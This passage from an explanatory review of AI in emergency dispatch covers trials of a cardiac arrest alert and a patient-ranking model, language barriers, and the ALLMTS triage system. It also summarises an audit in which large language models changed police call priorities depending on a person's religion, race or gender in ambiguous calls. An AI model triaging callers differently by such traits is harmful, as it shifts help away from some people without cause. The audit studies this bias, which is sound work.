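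Dispatchers missed 22 arrests in the alert group, compared with about 30 expected at the control group's rate. The best estimate is therefore that the alerts led them to recognise about eight more arrests, roughly a quarter of those they would have missed. The plausible range for the change in recognition runs from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 6.8, so the alerts could have had no benefit or could have prevented more than two thirds of the misses.

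### Did dispatchers ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the null result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts. The timing of recognition supports this explanation better than the recognition rate does. In the alert group, the alert appeared an average of 83 seconds into the call, and dispatchers recognised the arrest about 20 seconds later. In the control group, they recognised it 22 seconds after the hidden alert. Seeing the alert therefore seems to have saved only about two seconds, although dispatchers could have decided faster even in arrests they would have recognised anyway.

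Dispatchers who followed the instructions may also have lost much of the time the alert gained them, because they had to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing before deciding.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) suggest in *To explain or not to explain?* that dispatchers distrusted the system because it raised many false alarms and gave neither reasons nor a level of confidence. Dispatchers who disagreed with an alert could only follow it or ignore it, and they were still responsible for the decision.

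The number of alerts is unlikely to have been the problem. The software showed the centre's roughly 65 dispatchers 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or two or three a month each. "Alert fatigue" usually describes people who face far more. However, 2,122 of the alerts (82%) were false, and each dispatcher would have seen an alert for only about five of the arrests in the trial. Dispatchers' own suspicions of cardiac arrest were correct 56% of the time, so it was reasonable for them to trust their own judgement over a single alert.

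Zicari and colleagues raise other possibilities that nobody has tested. Dispatchers may have seen the alert as a way to expose their mistakes. They had also helped design it, and may have preferred a design that put little pressure on them to respond. A sound might have conveyed more urgency.

An explanation might help dispatchers judge an alert. Amann and colleagues suggest highlighting the words that most influenced the model, so that a dispatcher could notice a remark they had dismissed earlier in the call. But they cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow a model's predictions and made wrong predictions harder to spot. A dispatcher would also have to take in the explanation within seconds while talking to a frightened caller.

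They also point out that any system that gives no reasons is hard to test. Dispatchers have to trust it for a trial to show a benefit, but the trial is supposed to provide the evidence that would justify their trust.

### What would following every alert have cost?

If dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, 22 in the alert group and 32 in the control group, but would have sent 1,519 more emergency ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest. The full response to a cardiac arrest also includes a car with a doctor.

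Dispatchers in the trial started CPR instructions in about 69% of the arrests they recognised. At that rate, only about 37 of the 54 callers would have received instructions.

The estimate of 1,519 ambulances assumes that dispatchers would have acted on every alert without checking it. Asking the two questions again could have let them rule out many false alerts without sending anyone. It could also have led them to dismiss some real arrests, since a caller who has mistaken gasping for breathing may give the same answer again.

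The model also processed only 74.7% of the calls during the trial, because the servers were too small for the load. The downtime was spread evenly across the day and across dispatchers, so it probably did not bias the comparison, and the researchers extended the trial to make up for it. Downtime would matter more in routine use, where a model that detects 85% of arrests but processes only 75% of calls would flag about 64% of arrests.

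Services may be able to gain as much time without a model. Byrsell also compared Swedish arrest calls before and after dispatchers received training and a new decision support system called STEP, which replaced criteria-based dispatch. The median time to recognition fell from 113 to 94 seconds, about the same gain that Blomberg and colleagues calculated if dispatchers had followed every alert. Callers gave compressions on the dispatcher's instructions in 75% of calls, up from 61%, and the first compression came 40 seconds sooner. However, dispatchers took 22 seconds longer to send the ambulance. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed.

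### Ranking waiting patients in Sweden

Spangler and colleagues ran their trial at two dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland between February 2021 and December 2024. The regions have about 499,000 people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. The centres usually keep an ambulance free for the next life-threatening call, so the patients who have to wait when ambulances run short are mostly low-priority. The median age of patients in the trial was 77.

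*Machine Learning Assisted Differentiation of Low Acuity Patients at Dispatch (MADLAD)*, a registry entry copied on trials.co, describes a trial in which dispatchers pressed a button to compare waiting patients. The software then randomly either marked the patient with the highest risk score or kept the scores hidden. Dispatchers did not use the comparison when something else would decide between the patients, such as distance from the ambulance or a patient lying outside in the cold. The protocol encouraged dispatchers to follow the mark but did not require it.

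The researchers judged which patient was sickest using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, such as pulse, temperature and level of consciousness. A higher score means a greater risk of deterioration. They calculated each patient's score from the ambulance crew's first measurements. A dispatcher's decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to either patient if the highest score was a tie.

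| | Scores hidden | Highest-risk patient marked |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | 585 | 660 |
| First ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| First ambulance went to the patient the model ranked highest | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median time from comparison to dispatch | 202 seconds | 96 seconds |

Sending the ambulance to a random patient would have been correct 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers without the model did 6.8 points better than chance, and dispatchers with it did 12.6 points better. The 5.8-point difference is about one more correct decision in every 17 situations.

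Spangler and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct decision were 28% higher with the model (odds ratio 1.28, 95% interval 1.00 to 1.63, P = .047). The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a 63% increase in the odds.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 81% of situations when they could see the mark, compared with 54% when the scores were hidden. Seeing the mark also cut their decision time by more than half, although the researchers had not planned to analyse this. The first patient's median total wait fell only from 32 minutes to 29.

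### How strong is the Swedish result?

Spangler and colleagues planned a trial of 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis. Even 1,500 was probably too few. They expected the model to raise the share of correct decisions from 65.3% to 70.3%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 1,365 situations in each group, not the planned 750, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

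Some vital signs were also missing. The researchers filled most of the gaps with hospital measurements and estimated the rest statistically. They acknowledge that using different random numbers in the estimation could change whether the result was statistically significant.

The two groups were also unequal in size. Dispatchers pressed the button for 1,845 comparisons, and the software showed the model's choice in 969 and hid it in 876. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher had started a new one involving the same patients before sending an ambulance. The software had originally hidden the scores in 200 of those. Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers tried again in the hope of seeing the model's choice. They doubt that this biased the result, because the software gave repeated comparisons of the same patients the same assignment and the patients in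 the two groups were similar.

Lee and colleagues rated the Swedish trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising some concerns.

The choice of NEWS as the outcome is a strength, but a limited one. Judging dispatchers by the outcomes the model had learned to predict would have favoured the model, so Spangler and colleagues chose NEWS because vital signs do not depend on those outcomes. But they had also set the weights in the model's combined score to make it behave like NEWS. Dispatchers were not trying to match NEWS, and may have given priority to something that vital signs do not capture, such as severe pain from a broken hip.

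A second analysis gave a similar result. At the first centre, the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst combined outcome in 69.6% of situations with the model and 63.0% without it. The model had been trained to predict this combined outcome, so the result is weaker evidence that dispatchers made better decisions.

### Why might a ranking work better than an alert?

The two systems asked different things of dispatchers.

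| | Copenhagen alert | Swedish ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Is this patient in cardiac arrest? | Which waiting patient gets the next ambulance? |
| When the advice appeared | Unprompted, during the call | When the dispatcher asked for it |
| How often it was right | About one alert in five | About 72% of situations |
| Cost of following wrong advice | An unnecessary emergency response | A sicker patient waits longer |
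| Correct decisions without advice | 90.5% | 62.5% |
| Correct decisions with advice | 93.1% | 68.3% |

An alert interrupts a dispatcher who is listening to a caller and may already have formed an opinion. The Swedish dispatchers instead asked for the model's advice at a natural pause, when they had to choose between patients whom nurses had given similar priorities. They could discuss the advice with the nurses who had taken the calls before acting on it.

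Following the advice also took more resources in Copenhagen than in Sweden. In Sweden, an ambulance was about to go out whichever patient the dispatcher chose, so following the model used nothing extra. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who followed an alert against their own judgement had to send an ambulance and a doctor, probably to someone who did not need them.

These differences make the Swedish result easier to understand, but neither trial shows that the form of the advice caused that result. The trials also differed in the condition, the country, the staff and the room for improvement. Showing the same model's output both ways at the same centre would be a better test.

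In both trials, the researchers calculated that dispatchers would have done better by always following the model. In Sweden, the first ambulance would have gone to the patient with the highest NEWS in 72.2% of situations instead of 68.3%. Dispatchers overrode the model in about a fifth of situations, so in those cases it must have picked that patient about 20 percentage points more often than they did. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that dispatchers who always followed the model would have missed fewer cardiac arrests but sent extra ambulances.

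Zicari and colleagues argue that letting dispatchers ignore the model may lead to deaths if it catches more arrests than they do, but that forcing them to obey it would overrule them when they are right. The trials do not settle this, because both calculations were made after the fact and assume that everything else in the call would have stayed the same.

### Ignored advice and followed mistakes

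Doctors often ignore accurate models too. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes an emergency-department study of RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score that predicted patients' outcomes at least as well as clinicians' intuition. The score's area under the curve was 0.84, but doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they received. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar whether or not doctors received the score.

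Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring algorithms, cites a definition with two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice.

Commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, can be common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem in practice, because the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and then made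 12 of the next 40 wrong.

Evidence from other settings is similar. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model's advice even when it was wrong.

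None of these studies involved dispatchers, and the two dispatch trials provide little evidence about over-reliance. The clearest sign of it comes from Sweden, where the colour of the mark showed how confident the model was. The model's choice had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of the confident cases and 67.4% of the others, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often (81.7% and 80.3%). They evidently trusted the model without paying much attention to the colour. The odds of following the model fell by about 2% a month, which could be due to chance but would add up over several years.

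The Copenhagen trial could not detect omission errors, because it randomised only calls the model had already flagged and the model monitored every dispatcher's calls. Dispatchers who get used to alerts might treat their absence as reassurance, which would be dangerous because the model missed 15% of arrests and was offline for a quarter of calls. Detecting omission errors would require comparing dispatchers with and without the system, for example by switching it on and off by shift.

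Commission errors are also hard to detect in the Copenhagen data. The researchers excluded false alerts from the main comparison. They did report how often dispatchers sent the full cardiac arrest response to patients with false alerts, but that figure combines both groups, so it does not show whether seeing a false alert made dispatchers more likely to send the full response.

The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups. Blomberg and colleagues note that dispatchers may have learned from the alerts and become better at recognising arrests without them, which would have made the alerts look less useful. Spangler and colleagues checked for this in Sweden and found no improvement over time in the decisions dispatchers made without the model.

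### Why the trials cannot show an effect on survival

The Copenhagen trial did not include survival as an outcome. The researchers told Zicari and colleagues that a study of patient outcomes would have needed several centres or about eight years. This is because the expected benefit was small. If the alerts led dispatchers to recognise eight more arrests, and about one patient in ten survives, there would be at most about one extra survivor. Crews recorded a return of the patient's own circulation in 31.8% of the alert group and 28.9% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

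The Swedish trial's main outcome was which patient the ambulance reached first. It counted deaths within 30 days, but only as a small part of the combined outcome. Reaching a sicker patient sooner may prevent harm, but these patients were low-priority and had already waited about half an hour, and the trial did not test whether the order changed what happened to them.

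## What happens when caller and dispatcher do not share a language?

Callers who speak little of the dispatcher's language tend to get help later. In four studies of cardiac arrest calls from the United States and Australia, dispatchers took 18 to 73 seconds longer to recognise the arrest when there was a language barrier. None of the studies was large enough to show whether more patients died as a result. Telephone interpreters help callers understand, but reaching one takes so long that dispatchers usually do not use one. Machine translation could shorten the wait, but it can also make errors that the dispatcher cannot notice.

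### Delays in cardiac arrest calls

The most detailed evidence comes from King County, where Bradley, Fahrenbruch and colleagues examined 971 confirmed cardiac arrests from 2004 to 2008 (*Bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, 2011). In 57 of them (5.9%), the dispatcher had noted a language barrier, with comments such as "broken English". Bystanders gave CPR to 64.3% of the patients in those calls and 77.5% of the others.

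About half of that gap came from callers who did CPR without the dispatcher's instructions. They made up 12% of the fluent callers and 5% of those with limited English. Better interpreting would not change this half, but CPR classes in other languages might.

Five of the 57 patients (8.8%) survived to leave hospital, compared with 151 of 914 (16.5%) when the caller spoke fluent English. This difference could be due to chance, because the study had only a 22% probability of detecting a gap of that size. The study also included only arrests that the dispatcher suspected during the call, so the figures leave out any patients whose arrests were missed because of a language barrier.

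Other services report similar delays. *Disparities in telephone CPR access and timing during out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Nuño, Bobrow and colleagues, 2017) found a Spanish language barrier in 39 of 3,398 calls in the Phoenix area. *I'm sorry, my English not very good* (Perera, Birnie and colleagues, 2021) compared 50 Australian calls with a language barrier to 100 without one. *Comparison of Emergency Medical Dispatch Systems for Performance of Telecommunicator-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Sanko, Feng and colleagues, 2021) studied 597 cardiac arrest calls in Los Angeles, 61 of them from people with limited English, before and after the city changed its script.

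| Service | Calls with a barrier | Seconds to recognition (barrier / no barrier) | Seconds to first compression on instructions (barrier / no barrier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| King County, median | 57 | 84 / 50 | 237 / 163 |
| Phoenix, mean | 39 | 161 / 87 | 291 / 174 |
| Australia, median | 50 | 103 / 85 | 292 / 248 |
| Los Angeles, old script, median | 26 | 175 / 104 | 264 / 231 |
| Los Angeles, new script, median | 35 | 102 / 70 | 200 / 179 |

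The Australian gap in compressions could be due to chance. Dispatchers there recognised a similar share of arrests in both groups, and thirty-day survival did not differ, though with 50 calls only a very large difference in survival would have been detectable.

Part of the delay occurs before anyone asks about the patient. In Australia, dispatchers took a median of 29 seconds to get the address from callers with a language barrier and 14 seconds from other callers. In Los Angeles, dispatchers had difficulty identifying the address in about 41% of calls from people with limited English, compared with 10% of other calls.

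Some people with limited English may not call at all. Nearly three-quarters of the Spanish speakers surveyed for *Impact of Primary Spoken Language as a Social Determinant of Health* expected some problem with calling 911, such as the language, their immigration status or the cost. About 19% of Los Angeles residents have limited English, but Sanko and colleagues found that such callers made 9% of the cardiac arrest calls in the first period of their study and 11% in the second. In Phoenix, Nuño and colleagues found far fewer Spanish-barrier calls than the 286 cardiac arrests a year they expected in that population. These call counts are weak evidence of under-use, because a relative or neighbour who speaks English may have made the call.

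### Which crew the dispatcher sends

King County sends a basic crew of firefighters trained as emergency medical technicians to every medical call as soon as the dispatcher has the address, and adds an advanced crew of paramedics if the patient's life may be in danger. *The Effect of Language Barriers on Dispatching EMS Response* (Meischke, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) compared 272 calls in which the dispatcher had noted a language barrier with 272 others, matched by dispatcher and complaint.

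Dispatching the basic crew took 33% longer when there was a language barrier, though this was only 18 seconds at the median. Dispatching paramedics took 43% longer, or 40 seconds. The delay to the first crew was largest for chest pain, at 78%, and there was no clear delay for unconscious patients. The researchers warn that delays could be much longer in services that ask more questions before sending anyone.

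Dispatchers also chose the wrong crew more often. When they had sent paramedics to a caller with a language barrier, the odds that the first crew on scene would cancel them were 3.7 times as high as for other callers. The researchers take this as a sign that dispatchers are being cautious, and conclude that the county generally serves these callers well. But the odds of the more dangerous error, sending a basic crew that then has to call for paramedics, were also about twice as high, though this result just missed statistical significance (95% interval 0.94 to 4.71).

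An earlier King County study, *Emergency communications with limited English proficiency populations*, found that dispatchers sent both crews together in 20% of calls from people with limited English and 38% of other calls. This suggests too little help rather than too much, which is hard to reconcile with the later study's result. The later study could have missed part of the problem because it compared calls with the same complaint code. If a language barrier led the dispatcher to choose the wrong code, the call was compared with others under that code.

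Nurses on phone lines seem to be more cautious when a caller needs an interpreter. *Comparing healthcare needs by language* cites an American study in which nurses rated these calls as more urgent, although the complaints were no different. Someone other than the patient was also more likely to be on the phone in these calls.

No study has followed enough patients to show how these errors affect patient outcomes. *The Need for More Prehospital Research on Language Barriers* (Tate, 2015) reviewed 22 studies, six of them about dispatch. Of those six, only the King County cardiac arrest study reported a patient outcome.

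### Why dispatchers avoid interpreters

Most American centres can bring in a telephone interpreter through a commercial service, but dispatchers used one in only 29% of the King County calls with a language barrier. In Los Angeles the share was 27% before the script changed and 31% after. Dispatchers say that they do not trust the quality of the interpreting, that connecting takes too long, and that callers hang up while they wait.

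In King County, reaching an interpreter took an average of 158 seconds from the start of the call. The last 49 seconds came after the interpreting service had answered, and much of that time was spent exchanging identification numbers for the centre and the operator. Using an interpreter added a median of 52 seconds to the basic crew's dispatch and 118 seconds to the paramedics'. (The paper's text gives the first increase as 82%, but its table gives 94%, which fits 52 extra seconds on a median of 55.) In 45% of these calls, the dispatcher sent the first crew before the interpreter came on the line.

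These comparisons make interpreters look slower than they are, because dispatchers probably call one for the hardest conversations. Meischke, Ike and colleagues (2014), in *Delivering 9-1-1 CPR Instructions to Limited English Proficient Callers*, avoided this problem by assigning the method at random. They recruited 139 people over 40 in King County who spoke Spanish, Mandarin or Cantonese and little English. Each heard in their own language that a family member, represented by a manikin, was not awake or breathing, and then called a mock 911 line. A former dispatcher read the CPR script word for word, rephrased it in simpler words when the caller was confused, or brought in an interpreter.

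| | Script only | Rephrasing allowed | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first compression | 176 seconds | 168 seconds | 288 seconds |
| Compressions per minute | 93 | 92 | 83 |
| Mean depth (38 mm needed) | 19 mm | 23 mm | 27 mm |
| Full release between compressions | 80% | 84% | 94% |

Using an interpreter added a delay of nearly two minutes. Almost all the participants who had one said they understood the instructions better, but their compressions were still too shallow, and the only clear improvement was that they released the chest more fully. Their slower compression rate may have come from the interpreters, who had no training in counting at the right speed. The researchers suggest giving interpreters a metronome.

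The experiment could not test whether an interpreter helps the dispatcher find out what is wrong, which might be the main benefit, because the participants already knew that the patient was unconscious and not breathing. Waiting for an interpreter may be worthwhile when the caller cannot explain the problem, but it may waste time when the dispatcher already suspects a cardiac arrest and only needs the caller to push on the chest.

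A dispatcher who speaks the caller's language can avoid the delay of bringing in an interpreter. Language on the Move's *Emergency service provision in linguistically diverse societies* describes an American study in which transferring Spanish-speaking callers to a telephone interpreter almost doubled the response time, while passing them to a bilingual colleague in the same room left it nearly unchanged. Centres can hire bilingual dispatchers for one or two common languages, but no centre can cover every language on every shift.

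### How the meaning gets lost

To recognise cardiac arrest, dispatchers rely on asking whether the patient is breathing normally. A caller who understands "breathing" but not "normally" may say yes about a patient who is gasping.

"Yes" is also ambiguous. Meischke and colleagues cite research on Chinese speakers, for whom "yes" can mean "I'm listening" or "that's possible". They also cite a study in which callers were offended when dispatchers repeated a scripted question word for word, which led to conflict and lost time. Even so, 12 of the 22 Washington State centres that gave CPR instructions did not let dispatchers change the wording. Rephrasing made no significant difference in the simulation, but the simulation tested instructions rather than questions. Ambiguous answers could also affect automated calls. New Orleans' voice agent does not transfer callers who confirm that their crash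 has already been reported, so someone who politely says "yes" without understanding the question could be kept from reaching a person.

An interpreter can resolve such misunderstandings but changes the conversation. Everything has to be said twice, so the dispatcher cannot cut in when the caller mentions something alarming. The dispatcher also hears the caller's account in the interpreter's calm voice. Carroll, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) surveyed police dispatchers for *Serving limited English proficient callers*. The dispatchers found three-way calls hard to manage and worried about the safety of the officers they were sending.

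Families often find their own interpreter. The ambulance crews interviewed for *Perceptions of Prehospital Care for Patients With Limited English Proficiency* all said it helped when a bystander or child could interpret on the scene. On the phone, a child may have to judge whether a parent's breathing is normal and describe it. The child may be the fastest interpreter available, but the dispatcher cannot check the translation.

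Shorter scripts can avoid some of these problems. In December 2014, Los Angeles replaced the Medical Priority Dispatch System with its own script, which had fewer questions and did not repeat any the caller had already answered. Dispatchers also began to treat a vague answer about breathing as a sign of gasping. Among callers with limited English, the share who gave compressions on the dispatcher's instructions rose from 7 of 26 (27%) to 22 of 35 (63%). Among fluent speakers, it rose from 50% to 60%. Sanko and colleagues' text gives the first increase as 28% to 69%, but the counts in their table support the lower figures. Use of interpreters hardly changed, so it cannot explain the improvement.

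This is the most encouraging result for callers with limited English, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison of a few dozen calls, and some of the researchers worked for the fire department that wrote the script. A script that treats vague answers as gasping will raise more false alarms, especially among callers whose answers are vague because of their English. The researchers did not count false alarms because they looked only at confirmed cardiac arrests. Survival was almost identical, with 3 of 26 patients leaving hospital alive under the old script and 4 of 35 under the new one.

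### What software could change

Software could identify the caller's language from a few seconds of speech, show the dispatcher a written translation, and speak the dispatcher's questions in the caller's language, which would remove the wait for an interpreter. In an earlier review of 30 Spanish calls, Meischke and colleagues found that connecting to the interpreter and exchanging billing details took almost a minute. If the same applied in their simulation, instant translation would cut the two-minute delay by about half. The rest probably came from taking turns, which software would shorten only if it could translate while people were still talking.

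Translation software has to recognise spoken words before it can translate them, which is difficult on emergency calls. Even the system tuned to French emergency calls made 16 errors per 100 words. If errors were spread at random, about four in five ten-word sentences would contain at least one at that rate. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share is probably lower. Many errors are harmless, but losing the "not" in "he is not breathing" reverses the meaning.

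People speaking a second language often have an accent, which makes their speech harder for software to recognise, including for Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model. Translating the caller's first language could therefore work better than transcribing their halting English, if the software recognises that language well. Performance will vary between languages because developers have far more recordings of some than of others.

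Errors in translated text are also harder to spot. When a caller's English is poor, the dispatcher can hear the hesitation and ask again, but a translation system usually produces fluent sentences even when the translation is wrong. Some speech recognition systems also write words nobody spoke, particularly during silence or noise. A dispatcher who reads "he is sleeping" cannot tell whether the caller said that or something closer to "he won't wake up". Reading the translation back to the caller would catch some of these mistakes but take a few seconds.

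None of the dispatch studies described here tested machine translation, so its speed and accuracy on real emergency calls remain an open question. When nobody on the scene could interpret, many of the ambulance crews preferred translation apps to the telephone interpreter. This preference shows that the apps are convenient, which matters in an emergency, but not that they are accurate.

### Do language models judge the same call differently?

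A model may judge a call unfairly even when the call is translated correctly. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models change the priority of a police call when the caller describes a person differently. The study used 15 pairs of short transcripts in English and Mandarin. The two versions in a pair differed in one detail, such as whether a suspect wore Islamic dress, was a Black man, or was male or female. Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, gave each call one of five priorities from the Police Priority Dispatch System, the police counterpart of the medical protocol. Each model judged each version 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 decisions.

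In the six scenarios that described violence in progress, the detail made almost no difference. In the other nine, which were ambiguous, such as a man loitering near a monument, it moved the priority up or down by an average of 0.21 of a level. All 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these ambiguous scenarios.

| Detail changed | Average shift in English | Average shift in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
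| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 |
| All | 0.133 | 0.128 |

The shifts did not follow a simple stereotype. When a man left a backpack in a subway station, signs that he was Muslim raised the priority by an average of 0.39 levels in English, equivalent to moving about four in ten calls up one level. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument for half an hour, the same signs lowered the priority, mainly because of a few models. Claude lowered it by 1.7 levels in English and 2 in Mandarin. A caller followed home got higher priority if she was a woman, but lower priority in English if the follower was described as Black. The paper cites research on human dispatchers that found racial bias in the opposite direction.

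Averaged over all the calls, the priority moved by 0.27 of a level for DeepSeek but by 0.03 for Llama 4 Maverick, so a centre would need to test the particular model it planned to use.

The models in the audit ran on a setting meant to remove randomness, so the 30 runs differed only in ten pairs of opening and closing phrases, each used three times. The runs are closer to ten independent results than to 30, so the published P values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each category also had only five scenarios. There were no correct answers to compare with, so a shift shows inconsistency but not which version was right.

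The audit compared two versions of a call within each language, so it did not test whether a Mandarin speaker gets a lower priority than an English speaker who reports the same event. A professional interpreter produced the Mandarin transcripts, so the results are also weak evidence of how the models would triage a frightened caller with poor English and a bad phone line. Some of the companies have since released newer models.

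Hospital triage offers indirect evidence of how the label "needs an interpreter" affects automated decisions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 352 descriptions of children in an emergency department, then added one sentence about the patient's background. The prompt told the models to ignore such information. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its urgency rating in 26% of cases when the sentence said the family needed an interpreter and in 19% when it said they spoke English, so most of the effect came from adding any sentence at all.

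With the interpreter sentence, the model rated 17% of the children as more urgent than before and 9% as less urgent. With the English sentence, it rated 5% as more urgent and 14% as less urgent. A version of the model trained on triage cases changed its answer in only about 6% of cases for either language. These tests used tidy written notes on children who were already in hospital, and a phone call gives a model much less information.

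### What an average hides

A model can have high overall accuracy and still perform poorly for a small group of callers. Suppose a service has 1,000 cardiac arrests, and 60 of the callers have a language barrier, close to King County's share. If a model recognises 88% of the arrests in the other 940 calls but only 40% in those 60, its overall sensitivity is still 85%. A buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the model missed most of the arrests in calls with a language barrier.

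Averages can also hide differences that cancel out. Guey and colleagues found almost the same overall shift in English and Mandarin, because gender affected the models more in Mandarin and race affected them more in English. Results also depend on what is measured. *Community Socioeconomic Status and Dispatcher-Assisted Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* found that dispatchers recognised a similar share of arrests in rich and poor districts, but took an average of 64 seconds in the poorest and 44 in the richest.

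Cardiac arrests are too rare to test quickly whether triage misses more of them when callers have a language barrier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 75%, a study needs about 250 arrests in each language group. If arrests were as rare as in Copenhagen, that would take about 38,000 calls from people with a language barrier. Such callers made 3.3% of the medical calls in the King County sample, so the two centres, which handle about 96,000 medical calls a year, would need roughly 12 years to collect enough. Testing Spanish or Somali alone would take longer. Detecting the survival gap that Bradley and colleagues saw would take about 290 arrests in each group.

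Smaller studies can catch large failures but easily miss moderate ones. If a model recognises 40 of 50 cardiac arrests in one language, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Centres could pool recordings in the same language, or start by testing whether the software gets the address right. Every call involves an address, and the ambulance cannot set out without it. About 140 calls per language would probably reveal a drop in accuracy from 95% to 85%.

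## Can language models and voice agents handle emergency calls?

Language models can apply a triage guideline to a written note about as accurately as experienced nurses, and they can write more complete CPR instructions than dispatchers gave in recorded calls. But researchers have tested them almost entirely on written notes, old recordings and simulated callers, so it is unclear how well they would handle a frightened person on the phone. In laboratory tests, voice agents, which have to hold that conversation, have spoken over callers, misheard names and ended a 911 callback in which a crying caller said nothing was wrong.

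### Asking a model how urgent a case is

The simplest way to use a language model for triage is to describe a case and ask how urgent it is. One of the 18 dispatch studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed did this with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model agreed with paramedics on 76.5% of written scenarios, and on 93.8% of those where the whole panel of paramedics agreed. Lee and colleagues had serious concerns about the study's methods and its relevance to practice.

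In *ALLMTS* (October 2026), Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues asked a stronger model, GPT-5.2, the same kind of question. The model read notes like those a nurse writes during a call and chose a level of care, from calling 911 to staying at home. It chose a more urgent level than the correct answer in 44% of 566 scenarios and a less urgent one in 10%. Models asked directly can also be inconsistent, as Guey and colleagues found by changing one detail about a person in an ambiguous police call.

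### How ALLMTS follows a guideline

Janiszewski and colleagues, most of whom work for the Polish software company Vstorm, designed ALLMTS so that the model never judges urgency itself. The system relies on 314 commercial guidelines that nurse lines already use for adult callers.

First, GPT-5.2 extracts the patient's age, sex and main reason for calling from the nurse's note. The software removes the guidelines that do not fit the patient and shortlists those whose text is closest to the note, because the full set of 314 would not fit in a prompt. GPT-5.2 then picks one guideline from the shortlist.

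Each guideline is a list of yes-or-no questions grouped by level of care, with the most urgent level at the top. The model answers every question from the note. Ordinary software then goes down the list to the first "yes" and recommends the level of care that question belongs to. For example, one question for a vomiting patient is whether the vomit contains blood, not counting a few red streaks that appeared only once. If the note describes one episode with a few streaks, the answer is "no" and the software moves on. Some questions lead to another guideline, and the system starts again there.

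A supervisor can trace each recommendation to one question and one answer, which is impossible with the Copenhagen cardiac arrest alert. But any fault in the guideline carries over to the system. NHS Pathways had no question about blue lips, so a model that followed it perfectly would also have put Theo Tuikubulau in category 2.

### How accurate ALLMTS was

LaGrange Medical Software, the company that owns the guidelines, produced the test scenarios. A language model drafted them, a nurse editor revised each one, a second nurse checked it, and a panel of five triage nurses validated those that remained. Each scenario tests one question in one guideline, and half are 81 words or shorter. The company has openly published 50 of the 566 scenarios.

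The researchers compared ALLMTS with GPT-5.2 alone, GPT-5.2 with web search, and GPT-5.2 with the full text of the guideline that ALLMTS had selected. The error rates in the table are shares of all scenarios.

| | 50 scenarios: correct | Under-triage | Over-triage | 566 scenarios: correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 98% | 2% | 0% | 95% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 with the guideline's text | 94% | 0% | 6% | 90% | 5% | 4% |
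| GPT-5.2 with web search | 38% | 14% | 48% | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 42% | 14% | 44% | 47% | 10% | 44% |

ALLMTS over-triaged none of the 50 scenarios, while over-triage without the guidelines reached 50%. The 50% comes from the version with web search, after the researchers converted its answers to a ten-level urgency scale. The paper's summary gives at most 2% for ALLMTS on these scenarios, but that figure comes from the full set.

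ALLMTS's main advantage over GPT-5.2 alone is that it sends fewer people to hospital unnecessarily. When the researchers grouped the recommendations into five broad levels of urgency, GPT-5.2 alone ranked 35% of the 566 scenarios too high, compared with 2% for ALLMTS. GPT-5.2 alone ranked 4% too low, and ALLMTS ranked 3% too low. The 3% includes nine scenarios for which ALLMTS gave no recommendation because it had answered "no" to every question. In a real service, a nurse could take over those cases.

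GPT-5.2 alone had not seen the guidelines, so some of its errors are disagreements with one company's rules rather than medical mistakes. Giving it the text of the right guideline raised its accuracy from 47% to 90%, and having it answer the questions one by one added another five percentage points. Sampling noise explains little of the gap. When the researchers ran the 50 scenarios ten times using the five broad levels, GPT-5.2 alone got 12 scenarios wrong in all ten runs, while ALLMTS got every scenario right at least once.

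The five nurses on the panel chose the correct level 94.4% of the time on the 50 published scenarios, or for about 47 of them, while ALLMTS chose it for 49. This gap is too small to show that the system is better than the nurses.

### Why the result may not carry over to calls

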